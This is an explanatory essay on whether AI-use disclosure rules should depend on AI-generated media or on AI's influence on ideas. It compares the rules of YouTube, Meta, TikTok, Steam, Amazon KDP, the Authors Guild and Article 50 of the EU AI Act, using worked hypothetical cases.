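# Should AI disclosure rules follow AI's influence on reasoning or only the media it produces?

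## What sets off a duty to disclose AI use?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT brought it into general use at the end of 2022, video platforms, scientific journals, universities and legislatures have written rules that require people to say when they have used it. The disclosure can range from a small label under a video to a paragraph at the end of a research paper. The rules differ in wording and penalties, but the difference with the widest effects is in the *disclosure trigger*, the fact that makes the duty apply. On a video platform, the trigger may be footage that looks real. At a journal, it may be paragraphs that a chatbot wrote, and under a few university guidelines it is the chatbot's part in the argument itself. The same piece of work can therefore require disclosure under one trigger but not under another.

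### The parts of a disclosure rule

Governments made organisations disclose things long before AI. *International Transparency*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares rules on company accounts, infectious disease and genetically modified food. It finds the same parts in all of them: a purpose, specified disclosers, defined information, a format and channel, and some means of enforcement. The chapter explains that such rules work by giving consumers or citizens information that changes their choices, which in turn gives the disclosers a reason to behave differently. Even an accurate notice achieves nothing this way if it changes nobody's choice.

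*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) breaks 43 bills and laws on AI-generated content, all but one of them American, into similar parts: which content is covered, in which uses, who must do what, by what technical means and to what standard, and the consequences of not complying. Content and use are separate questions, so the same AI-made picture of a politician might need a notice in an election advertisement but not in a satire.

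The duty can fall on the company that provides the AI or on the person who uses it. Providers usually meet it by *marking*, which means putting a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark or signed metadata, into whatever their system produces. Users meet it by *labelling*, which means adding a notice that people can see or hear. Who has the duty matters a good deal when AI contributes ideas, because a watermark can stay with a file or a passage of text but is lost when someone restates a suggestion in her own words.

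Rules also differ on whom to tell. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic speech, sorts proposed American rules by audience. Some require notice to a system's users, some to users and the public, and one to the public and the federal government. For scholarly publishing, *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors everything when they submit, and tell readers only as much as the risk to the science warrants. The timing of disclosure tends to depend on the audience. Someone about to talk to a chatbot needs notice before the conversation starts. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would hide any note about AI writing help until after publication, so that reviewers cannot hold it against people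 who write English as a second language. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes publishers and platforms that require writers to disclose from those that only encourage it.

The trigger determines whether a duty to disclose exists, but not what must be disclosed, and a rule can get either one wrong. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls the statement "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" often true but weak, because it applies equally to a grammar check and to a thesis taken from the AI. Xexéo proposes that authors describe AI's role in each section under several headings, including how the text was produced, who checked it and whether any record of the process survives.

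### Surface triggers, influence triggers and the responsibility exemption

A *surface trigger* depends on which images, sound or wording AI generated or altered in the published item. For example, Google's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the current rule for YouTube, requires creators to disclose AI footage that makes a real person appear to say something they never said. Ideas from a chatbot do not trigger disclosure, and YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* explicitly exempted them.

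Disclosure rules based on the media AI produces vary in how much they cover. Some of the American bills cover anything "generated in whole or in part" with AI, which read literally includes automatic spelling correction, while others cover only content that AI has significantly modified. Even the broadest rules apply only to the item itself, not to the reasoning behind it. Fábrega and colleagues define AI-generated content as media that AI produced entirely or that include direct portions of its output, so their definition excludes a thesis that AI suggested and a person put into her own words.

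An *influence trigger* applies when AI has shaped the ideas, judgements or decisions behind an item, whatever the item looks like. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation draft for research articles, would have authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement". The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) reserve their most detailed kind of statement for a few situations, including when generative AI has wholly constructed the arguments. Because the finished item alone can't show whether an influence trigger applies, the person who did the work has to remember how AI was used and recognise that use as influence.

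A *responsibility exemption* removes the duty to disclose AI use when a person has reviewed the AI output and takes responsibility for it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a publisher need not label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The exemption applies regardless of what the AI contributed.

An exchange on an online forum shows the reasoning behind such an exemption. In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, Fairless (2026) urged people who communicate research to declare their AI use. One reader replied that this was like making writers reveal whether they had used Microsoft Word or a typewriter, since the human author is responsible for the claims either way. Fairless compared AI instead to a calculator that makes errors at random. A reader given eighty pages of calculations would want to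 know that the author had used it, because authors are supposed to check their work and many probably don't. The two disagree about how reliably an author's name on a piece indicates that the work was checked, and a responsibility exemption is justified only to the extent that it does.

### One argument, made two ways

Suppose a writer argues that her city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and publishes the argument as a video, an article or a research paper. In version A, a chatbot proposes the thesis, picks the evidence and orders the argument, and she writes every word. In version B, she works out everything, down to the order of the paragraphs, and the chatbot writes the sentences.

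A surface trigger that covers wording requires disclosure for the article in version B but not in version A. An influence trigger does the reverse. If she reads her video script to the camera in her own voice, over her own footage, a trigger limited to AI images and sound requires disclosure in neither version, even though AI wrote every word she speaks in version B.

*Provenance* is the record of where something came from and how it changed. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for detecting AI ideas, separates prose provenance (who wrote the words) from idea provenance (who came up with the ideas). It counts as ideas whatever the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and the organisation. The distinction draws on an older psychological model of writing, which treats planning and turning the plan into prose as separate activities. Surface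 and influence triggers give the same result when the ideas and words share a source, whether human or AI. They give different results in Versions A and B, the two cases where one comes from a human and the other from AI.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) begins with two students. One types every word of an essay, but an AI proposed its central thesis during a twenty-turn conversation. The other dictates every goal over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist. The instructor who marks the essays cannot tell the difference.

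A case of version B may have occurred in August 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI* (Welch, 2026) reports that Druckenmiller confirmed he had used AI to write it. In *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026), Paul Gigot, the paper's editorial page editor, defends the piece and says the question is whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument". The *Journal* did not tell readers about the AI use before or after the admission. Gigot's defence depends on whose argument it was, as an influence trigger would. But Rajendhran and colleagues remark that he produced no chat logs or other evidence of how the piece was written.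 Readers therefore have only his word that the ideas were Druckenmiller's.

Both versions are simplifications, because a chatbot can be used at any point. Weaver and colleagues list eighteen research tasks it might help with, from idea generation to rewriting the reference list. Six stages are enough to describe most writing: question, search, plan, analysis, drafting and polishing. The road-charge writer may begin with only a dislike of traffic. If she asks what would make a good article, the chatbot can suggest looking at who gains and who loses from a charge. It can then find and summarise studies of other cities that she may never read herself. It can offer an outline in which the objection about fairness comes third and gets one paragraph. If she gives it traffic counts, it can choose a statistical method, write the code and interpret the result. Finally, it can draft the article and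 correct the grammar.

*Ideation* is the early stage of a project, when questions, theses, hypotheses and plans form before anyone drafts, and it influences the later stages. *TIB AIssistant* (2025) describes a research platform with a separate assistant for each step. In its worked example, the researcher takes ideas from the first assistant to a second, which helps turn them into research questions, and those questions then guide the literature search. A suggestion she accepts at the outset therefore affects which papers she sees. She also refines the ideas in conversation and picks the papers by hand, so her choices mix with the AI's suggestions at each step, which makes it harder to say afterwards how much each contributed.

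AI tools differ in how much of this they do. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI in research, describes a common arrangement, rather like version B, in which AI polishes text, formats citations and writes initial drafts while researchers remain responsible for the argument and the interpretation. At the other extreme, *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) discusses systems that can form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little supervision.

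Some influence is weaker than an outright proposal. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct contributions, where the AI itself introduces a requirement for the work, from indirect ones, where it asks a question or produces a draft and the person forms a new requirement in response. Suppose the chatbot only asks whether the charge would hurt people on night shifts, and the writer builds her whole article around them. Anyone drafting an influence trigger has to decide whose idea that was, a question the drafter of a surface trigger can ignore.

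### What a disclosure is for

The right trigger for disclosure depends on the rule's purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly argues that what companies should disclose about their AI training data depends on the goal of the rule. Disclosing AI use can serve at least five goals, which require disclosing different facts.

The most familiar reason to require disclosure is to stop people believing in events that never happened. For that purpose, viewers need to know that the scene did not take place, and the use of AI is almost incidental. One of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues collected accordingly covers deceptive footage made with AI "or other means". If the road-charge video shows an invented ten-mile queue on a real street, viewers need to know that the queue is invented, whether an AI model or an animator made it, but they don't need to know who thought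 of the video's thesis.

A reader deciding how far to trust the argument would want to know, in version A, whether anyone looked for studies that point the other way and whether the writer read the ones the chatbot picked. In version B the danger is that a smooth sentence misstates a study the writer understood, so the reader needs to know whether the writer checked the prose against her notes. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that disclosure can give readers this much. They argue that a notice would have to give the system, the prompt and the passage affected to help a reader evaluate a paper, and that authors faced with that burden will write one blanket line instead. They conclude that disclosure of writing help should be voluntary. However, their argument covers only AI that revises existing text for grammar, style and readability. They treat the creation of new sentences as a different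 thing, so their argument doesn't support voluntary disclosure in version B.

Credit depends on who did the part that earns it. In a policy argument or a research paper that part is mostly the thinking, which makes version A the troubling case, while in a poem it would be the wording. Small contributions may not count. Hosseini and colleagues compare AI polishing to the post office in a project that collects samples, which is indispensable but which no one acknowledges. Fair credit also does not require crediting the AI system. Resnik and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot bear moral responsibility, but that scientists should still disclose what it contributed so that they do not appear to have done that work themselves.

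Accountability requires a named person and some account of what that person checked. Resnik and colleagues add that if something goes wrong, a disclosure also gives investigators a documented record. A responsibility exemption serves this purpose, and some scholars would base disclosure rules on accountability alone. They argue that because nobody can reliably tell AI text from human text, rules should identify who is responsible for a text instead of who or what produced it. Resnik and colleagues reply that ghost authorship was always hard to detect too, and that this never made it acceptable. Accountability also doesn't tell readers how AI influenced the work. The writer in version A can review everything and put her name to it, and her readers will know whom to blame for a bad argument but not that a chatbot chose the studies.

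The remaining purpose of disclosure is to expose hidden persuasion, which concerns whoever is behind the AI. A company might tune its chatbot to favour road charges, or a client might pay it to. The model might also favour them without anyone intending it, and suggest the same thesis to a thousand writers, whose readers would then see what look like a thousand independent opinions. The relevant facts are which system was used, who runs it, on what instructions, and how many other people received the same suggestion. These facts matter far more in version A than in version B, although word choice can also tilt an argument. The writer can supply very little of this information. She knows which chatbot she used, but she has never seen its instructions, and in version A she was the first person it persuaded. The rest would have to come from the provider, which may not know the article exists.

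## What do platforms and online stores make creators disclose?

The large video platforms base their disclosure rules on the media AI produces, and so, with some complications, do the stores that sell games and self-published books. Google publishes long lists of what YouTube creators must disclose and what they may leave out.

### YouTube's rule

Creators uploading a video to YouTube see a setting called "AI use". Google requires them to answer yes if AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, generates a realistic scene that never happened, or creates music that is the main focus of the video. Its examples of content that creators must disclose include extra footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel promotion and a tornado moving toward a real city.

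Creators need not declare anything plainly unreal, such as a person riding a unicorn, or edits that only change how a video looks, such as beauty filters. Google also exempts what it calls production assistance, so a creator may use AI to come up with ideas and write an outline, script or title without declaring it. She may also clone her own voice for the narration. If the pictures are real, a video could therefore have an AI thesis, an AI script and an AI copy of her voice and need no declaration.

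YouTube no longer relies only on creators' answers. Its blog post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that from May 2026 the site would automatically label a video if the creator had not specified whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detected significant photorealistic AI use. YouTube may also label videos made with its own AI tools and files that carry C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin in a format developed by an industry coalition. Creators who think the detector made a mistake can usually change their answer to no, but not if the label came from YouTube's own tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review. Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk the removal of their videos or suspension from the YouTube Partner Programme, which lets them earn money on the site.

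When YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in March 2024, it covered realistic content made with "altered or synthetic media", including generative AI. Google now asks only about AI, so the rule no longer seems to cover ordinary editing that makes a real building appear to be on fire. Most labels used to appear in the expanded description, which viewers have to open, and YouTube put a prominent label on the video itself only for sensitive subjects such as health, elections and finance. Now every photorealistic AI video gets a label directly below the player, or over the picture in a Short. YouTube had no penalties in 2024 and promised only to consider them later. It still exempts the use of AI for scripts and ideas.

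Music fits the rule badly, because a song doesn't usually depict an event that might not have happened. In October 2026 YouTube's music app began labelling songs made primarily with generative AI, for instance when a model creates both the composition and the vocals. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube labels AI-generated music* that the company finds these songs with its own detection tools. In December YouTube began to exclude fully AI tracks from subscription payouts, so that more of the money goes to human artists. Hutchinson (2026) remarked in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that the change could raise more questions about where YouTube draws the line. A tune that a model composed and a human band recorded is an obvious hard case. Google still promises creators that disclosing AI use won't affect a video's eligibility to earn money. That promise may hold, because the exclusion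 depends on how the track was made, not the label, but a musician with a fully AI song now has a reason not to disclose it.

### Meta and TikTok

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, asks creators to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered, with or without AI. It does not require a label for still images, but it may add one if its systems detect a signal in the file that AI made the image. If the signal indicates only an AI edit, the notice appears in a menu instead of on the post. Meta is stricter than YouTube about sound. It requires a label on reels narrated with a realistic AI voiceover and makes no exception for creators who clone their own voices.

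Meta's current AI labels grew out of a video made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had altered it with AI. The Board then recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

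TikTok's Community Guidelines, included in the *Terms of Service Report* (2026) that the company filed with California in April, require a label on AI-generated or "significantly edited" content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people. Significant editing includes cutting a phrase to change its meaning or rearranging clips, so the Biden loop would probably qualify. TikTok exempts cartoon styles and generic text-to-speech narration, provided the voice does not belong to a recognisable person. It bans fake crisis footage and invented political endorsements even when labelled. ConductAtlas (2026), which keeps dated copies of platform terms, still found the labelling clause in a copy from 25 September 2026.

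### Steam and Amazon

Valve asks developers about AI in a survey they complete before releasing a game on Steam, its PC game store. Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI content into pre-generated material, made during development, and live-generated material, which the game produces while someone is playing. The documentation defines pre-generated content as anything made "with the help of AI tools", including code as well as art and sound. Developers who use live generation must also explain how they stop it from producing illegal content.

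In January 2026 Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure form. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to declare pre-made AI assets only if they appear in marketing or in content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". PCGamesN quotes Valve as saying that efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus of this section", and that the section covers content such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation. Developers therefore don't seem to have to disclose coding assistants, although the public documentation mentions code.

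The remake of *Tomb Raider* revealed some confusion about the new line. Its Steam page carried an AI disclosure, although its developers described the content of the finished game as human-crafted. One commentator, in *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI*, pointed out that if this was true, the game needed no disclosure. The answer on the form would be the same whether AI had influenced the game's design heavily or hardly at all.

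Amazon draws a different line for books on Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service. KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations, and classify a passage as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted, and needs no declaration, if the author created it and used AI to brainstorm ideas or to correct or improve the work.

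Amazon's rule depends on who wrote the first draft, not on how much AI wording survives. An author must declare a chapter drafted by a chatbot even if she has rewritten it until few of the chatbot's sentences remain, but she need not declare a chatbot's plot that she wrote up herself. Checking the text does not remove the duty, so there is no responsibility exemption. Authors only have to tell Amazon, though, which does not ask them in its guidelines to tell their readers.

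### The Authors Guild changes its mind about outlines

By contrast, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a Human Authored mark that lets authors advertise that a person wrote their book. The Guild's *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature* set out the original terms, which allowed AI for research and brainstorming as long as a person wrote the text. When the Guild opened the mark to non-members, its terms also allowed AI for outlining. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called these exceptions "a little disappointing", and authors also complained to the Guild.

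The Guild then removed the words "brainstorming" and "outlining." In its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, the Guild explained that it had meant to follow the US Copyright Office's guidance on AI-generated text, but that the two words could be read to cover detailed plans that replace human creativity and shape the manuscript. Research is still acceptable under the short definition in its *Human Authored Certification*.

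The Authors Guild's definition of "human authored" still covers only the text, not AI's influence on the author's ideas. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, authors may use AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level", and having it develop characters and plot "falls outside of the spirit" of the mark even if no AI text appears. The Guild would probably struggle to act against an author who did this, because the agreement she signs is about AI-generated text. It doesn't vet the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI material, and instead relies on identity checks, a signed promise and the threat of legal action.

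### The case for stopping at realistic media

The strongest argument for the video platforms' approach is that it targets a specific harm. A viewer who sees a convincing flood in a real town cannot tell from the footage that the flood never happened, but she can at least weigh an argument without knowing who thought of it. Google justifies its rule by saying that viewers want to know whether what they are watching is real. On this reasoning, AI matters only because it makes fakes easy to produce, and TikTok's rule, which covers deceptive editing of any kind, fits this reasoning better than YouTube's current rule. Meta's exemption for still images is harder to defend this way, since a fake photograph can mislead just as a fake video can.

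Platforms can also check files to some extent. Detectors can examine pictures and sound, and a growing number of AI tools put signals into their output, which some laws now require of providers. An idea that someone takes from AI and expresses in their own words carries no such signal. This helps explain why the video platforms don't require creators to disclose AI's help with ideas, but it can't be the whole explanation. Amazon requires authors to declare AI text, which is also hard to detect, so it relies on their honesty, but it doesn't ask them to declare ideas that came from AI.

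The third consideration is how many works would carry a label. Valve notes in its new form that many development environments now include AI tools, and a rule covering every use of them would put a notice on nearly every game. Even the narrower rule covers a great deal. In *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (2026), Washenko counted disclosures on about 20% of the demos in Steam's June 2026 festival. A community analysis of 63,600 releases, reported in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026), found them on half the games released that October, up from 1.7% in January 2024, when Valve added the rule. On Facebook, users saw AI labels on more than 360 million items in 29 days of October 2024. If labels also covered ideas and outlines, they might become so common that a missing label would be more informative than a label.

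Creators also have reason to want a narrow rule, because disclosure may reduce their sales. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, reports that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared Steam's disclosure to a "Scarlet Letter" and said it makes success much harder for a developer. Sweeney has a commercial interest in criticising Valve, whose Steam store competes with Epic's. But if labels do put buyers off, a wider duty would put honest developers at a disadvantage to those who say nothing.

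In a GamesIndustry.biz survey covered by PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think ...*, 88.4% of games workers wanted Valve to make developers declare any use of generative AI, and almost half disagreed with the January change. Partnership on AI's case study *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies* lists deciding where to draw the boundary among the challenges TikTok faced.

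### A doctor reads an AI script

If a real doctor asks a chatbot for a five-minute talk on when to stop taking blood-pressure tablets and reads it to the camera without checking it, YouTube requires no disclosure, because it counts the script as production assistance. Google requires a label when a video makes it appear that someone gave advice they never gave. An older version of the rule, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, used the example of simulated audio of a medical professional. This doctor did give the advice, in the sense that she said it aloud, so the video needs no label. Meta and TikTok would not require one either, since neither the picture nor the voice is synthetic.

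Suppose a second doctor researches and writes her own talk, checks every dose, and has a realistic AI double of herself deliver it because she hates being filmed. All three platforms require a label on her video, so viewers get a notice about her talk but not about the first one, which no doctor thought through.

The platforms' best reply is that labels are the wrong tool for bad medical advice. TikTok bans health misinformation that could cause significant harm and keeps less dangerous falsehoods out of its main recommendation feed, however the creator made them. These rules address false claims that a moderator or fact-checker catches, but not the viewer's assumption that the advice reflects a doctor's judgement. Most patients, unlike readers of an article on road charges, can't weigh the argument for themselves.

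### Versions A and B under each rule

The table shows how each rule applies to the road-charge writer's two versions, assuming her video has her reading to the camera over her own footage.

| Where she publishes | Version A: AI's argument, her words | Version B: her argument, AI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Video on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram | No label | No label |
| Book on Amazon KDP | Nothing to declare | She must inform Amazon |
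| Story of a game on Steam | Probably nothing to declare | She must declare it |
| Book with the Human Authored mark | Within the definition, against its spirit | Not eligible |

On the video platforms, only a change to the pictures or sound would affect whether a video needs a label, and the effect would be the same for both versions. Meta, TikTok and YouTube all require a label for a realistic AI traffic jam on a real street. If a synthetic voice replaces hers, Meta requires a label, TikTok exempts generic voices, and YouTube exempts a clone of her own voice.

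Valve's wording makes it unclear whether developers must disclose version A on Steam. The form covers any AI that developers use to create what reaches players, and a chatbot that plotted the whole story arguably helped create it, even if a human wrote every line of dialogue. PC Gamer took the form to mean finished art, sound and writing, which would exclude version A. A developer who read it more broadly would have to decide how much plotting help was enough to declare.

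## What does the EU AI Act require to be marked or labelled?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-made content that have applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike the platforms' rules, these duties are law, and a company that ignores them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Providers*, which put AI systems on the market, must let people know when they are dealing with an AI and must mark what their systems generate. *Deployers*, which use AI under their own authority, usually at work, must label deep fakes and some published text, and must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data. The Act deals separately with AI that helps to make decisions about individuals.

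The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets each duty. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Private individuals have no labelling duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The guidelines' examples include a student who uses AI to write homework and even a person who makes deep fakes and spreads them on social media. The exclusion doesn't cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or do it as part of a job. The road-charge writer is therefore a deployer if she is a freelance journalist, but probably not if she is a resident with a blog. If she is on a newspaper's staff, the newspaper is the deployer. A platform that only hosts her article is not a deployer, although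 the Commission encourages platforms to keep any labels and marks that come with the content.

### Notice that one is talking to an AI

Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first exchange. The European Commission says the purpose is to help people judge how far to trust the answers and to keep them from relying on the system too much. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". An AI agent that books or negotiates for someone must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for.

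Providers may skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI, but the Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not.

The duty does not extend to people who receive AI output through someone else. If a customer service worker uses an AI tool to write her replies, nobody has to tell the customer about the tool, because the customer is dealing with a person. Services that mix AI and human answers must disclose the AI ones, unless staff have properly reviewed and sent them. The road-charge writer will know that she is talking to a chatbot, but this duty does not require anyone to tell her readers about the conversation.

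### Marking what a system generates

Providers must also ensure that the audio, images, video and text their systems generate carry a machine-readable mark, and that people who come across the material can check for the mark. This requirement covers material that mixes AI output with human work, but not source code, single words or image captions.

The exclusions most relevant to influence concern what happens before the final output. The European Commission excludes an AI agent's intermediate steps, such as its reasoning and "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It also excludes systems that only select or rank existing material, such as music playlist generators. Suppose the road-charge writer asks an agent to research the question, and it reads sixty studies, discards forty-five and chooses a thesis. None of this needs a mark. If the agent then gives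 her only a list of links to the remaining fifteen, the list probably needs no mark either, although the guidelines do not discuss such a case. A prose summary of the same studies would need one.

The mark should indicate that AI generated or altered the content. It does not have to record how the work was made, and providers need not keep "a full provenance chain". For data protection reasons, the Commission does not want the mark to carry information about the person who made the content.

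The guidelines also separate *standard editing*, which needs no mark, from changes that affect the meaning, style or intent of a work. An AI system may correct spelling, polish phrasing lightly, translate a text, remove background noise or blur a face without marking the result. It must mark a summary, a paraphrase that goes beyond minor stylistic correction, a realistic imitation of a particular person's voice, or a picture from which it has removed someone in a way that changes the meaning. Because changes of style count, a draft needs a mark if a chatbot keeps every point of the writer's argument but rewrites it in a livelier voice. If the chatbot instead persuades her of the opposite conclusion and she writes the new draft herself, the draft needs no mark because the chatbot has not edited it.

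Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period until 2 December 2026 to start marking (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Some companies announced their methods earlier. Anthropic, for instance, explained in August how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Code of Practice

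Article 50 requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but does not name a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out practical steps for meeting the marking and labelling duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. It has one section for providers and one for deployers, and a company can sign either or both.

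The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have formally judged the Code adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply. Competent authorities still decide whether a signatory has met its obligations, according to Garina (2026) in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods work, and the Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the Code's.

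Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the Code, lists what the Code's signatories must do. They must mark images, sound, video and files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply on a screen, cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark, even though detection is less reliable in text. The Code does not require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. A thesis is usually a sentence or two long, so if a chatbot proposes one in a short reply, the Code requires no watermark, and the writer could paste the thesis into her article word for word without carrying over any mark.

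### Labelling deep fakes

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must label deep fakes in a way that people can notice without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The Code includes an icon with the letters "AI" that deployers can use.

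The European Commission interprets the definition of a deepfake broadly. It takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented shopper in an advertisement can count. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. If children or elderly people are likely to see the item, it may be enough that they would be fooled. The definition does not cover a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, mice arguing about cheese, or a real presenter walking in front of an AI animation of retreating glaciers.

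Films, satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. This applies, for example, when a studio makes a living actor look younger. Works that are both creative and informative fall under the ordinary labelling rule. Garina expects some uncertainty to last, because the line between a deep fake and ordinary editing depends on the case.

One of the guidelines' examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating her staff on the year's results. The video needs a label even though she may well have approved every word and the results may be real. Content can be inauthentic, meaning that it is not what it purports to be, even when what it conveys is true. On this reading, the doctor who has an AI double deliver her own carefully checked talk must label the video. The doctor who reads an unchecked chatbot script to the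 camera has not made a deep fake, since her face and voice are real. But if she also posts the script under the video, it becomes published text about public health, which falls under a different duty.

### Text that informs the public

Under Article 50, deployers must visibly label text that AI generated or manipulated only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission takes "published" to mean available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of readers, whether or not they pay. Informing includes conveying opinions as well as facts, so a newspaper column qualifies. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate.

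The guidelines' examples of text that needs a label include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, AI changes to a lifestyle article that compares diets for a particular disease, and a weather service's AI-written storm warning. The duty does not cover fantasy novels, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Text generated before 2 August 2026 needs a label only if it is published after that date.

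The duty therefore depends on both whether AI produced the wording and what the text is for. Steam and Amazon, by contrast, require creators to declare AI text in fiction too.

### The exemption for reviewed text

Public-interest text does not need the label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission has partly clarified both conditions.

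*Human review* means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. *Editorial control* means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has, and uses, the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spelling corrections, automated review, quick approval without real engagement, and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count. The exemption makes sense only if the review substitutes for the warning, and a cursory check cannot do that because it leaves readers with text whose claims no knowledgeable person has examined.

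*Editorial responsibility* means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The public should be able to easily find out who holds it and how to contact them, for example in a website's legal information.

The exemption doesn't cover a version that AI has substantively changed after the editor signed off. Suppose an editor approves an article at noon and the newspaper's software uses AI to condense it for the mobile app an hour later. The original stays exempt, but the condensed version needs a label or another review.

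The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Text | What people did with it | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article that AI altered or summarised | The editor-in-chief controlled it, and the publisher answers for it | No |
| Academic blog that AI altered | Colleagues peer-reviewed it, and the research centre answers for it | No |
| AI-written public safety warning | An official approved it, and the agency answers for it | No |
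| AI-written company sustainability report | Staff in relevant roles, such as compliance, reviewed it | No |
| AI translation of a human-written article | A person reviewed the translation | No |
| Website of AI articles on EU policy | Nobody deliberately reviewed them | Yes |
| AI articles that a second AI system edited | An editor made a superficial grammar check | Yes |
| Self-published AI book on climate change | No competent person or organisation reviewed it | Yes |

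The safety warning example fits oddly with the others, because it mentions only that an official approved the text. Presumably the official has to engage with the text's substance, since cursory approval does not count elsewhere. The EU goes further than Amazon on the climate book, because its author must disclose the AI text to her readers and not only to Amazon.

Companies that sign the deployers' part of the Code promise to have review policies and to ensure that somebody holds editorial responsibility. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that media organisations may rely on their existing editorial procedures. The guidelines do not require publishers to tell readers that they are using the exemption, so a reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a person wrote the article or reviewed what AI wrote.

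### Versions A and B under Article 50

Version B, in which the chatbot writes up the road-charge writer's own argument, is fairly easy to classify. The article needs a label unless the exemption applies, because AI generated the text and a city's traffic policy is a matter of public interest. The exemption would apply at a newspaper whose editor checks the substance. The Druckenmiller op-ed would probably have qualified too, if the *Journal*'s editors had examined its claims. If the writer publishes on her own professional website, she may be able to act as her own reviewer, though a court might be stricter. The guidelines require relevant knowledge and deliberate examination, but they do not require the reviewer to be someone other than the author.

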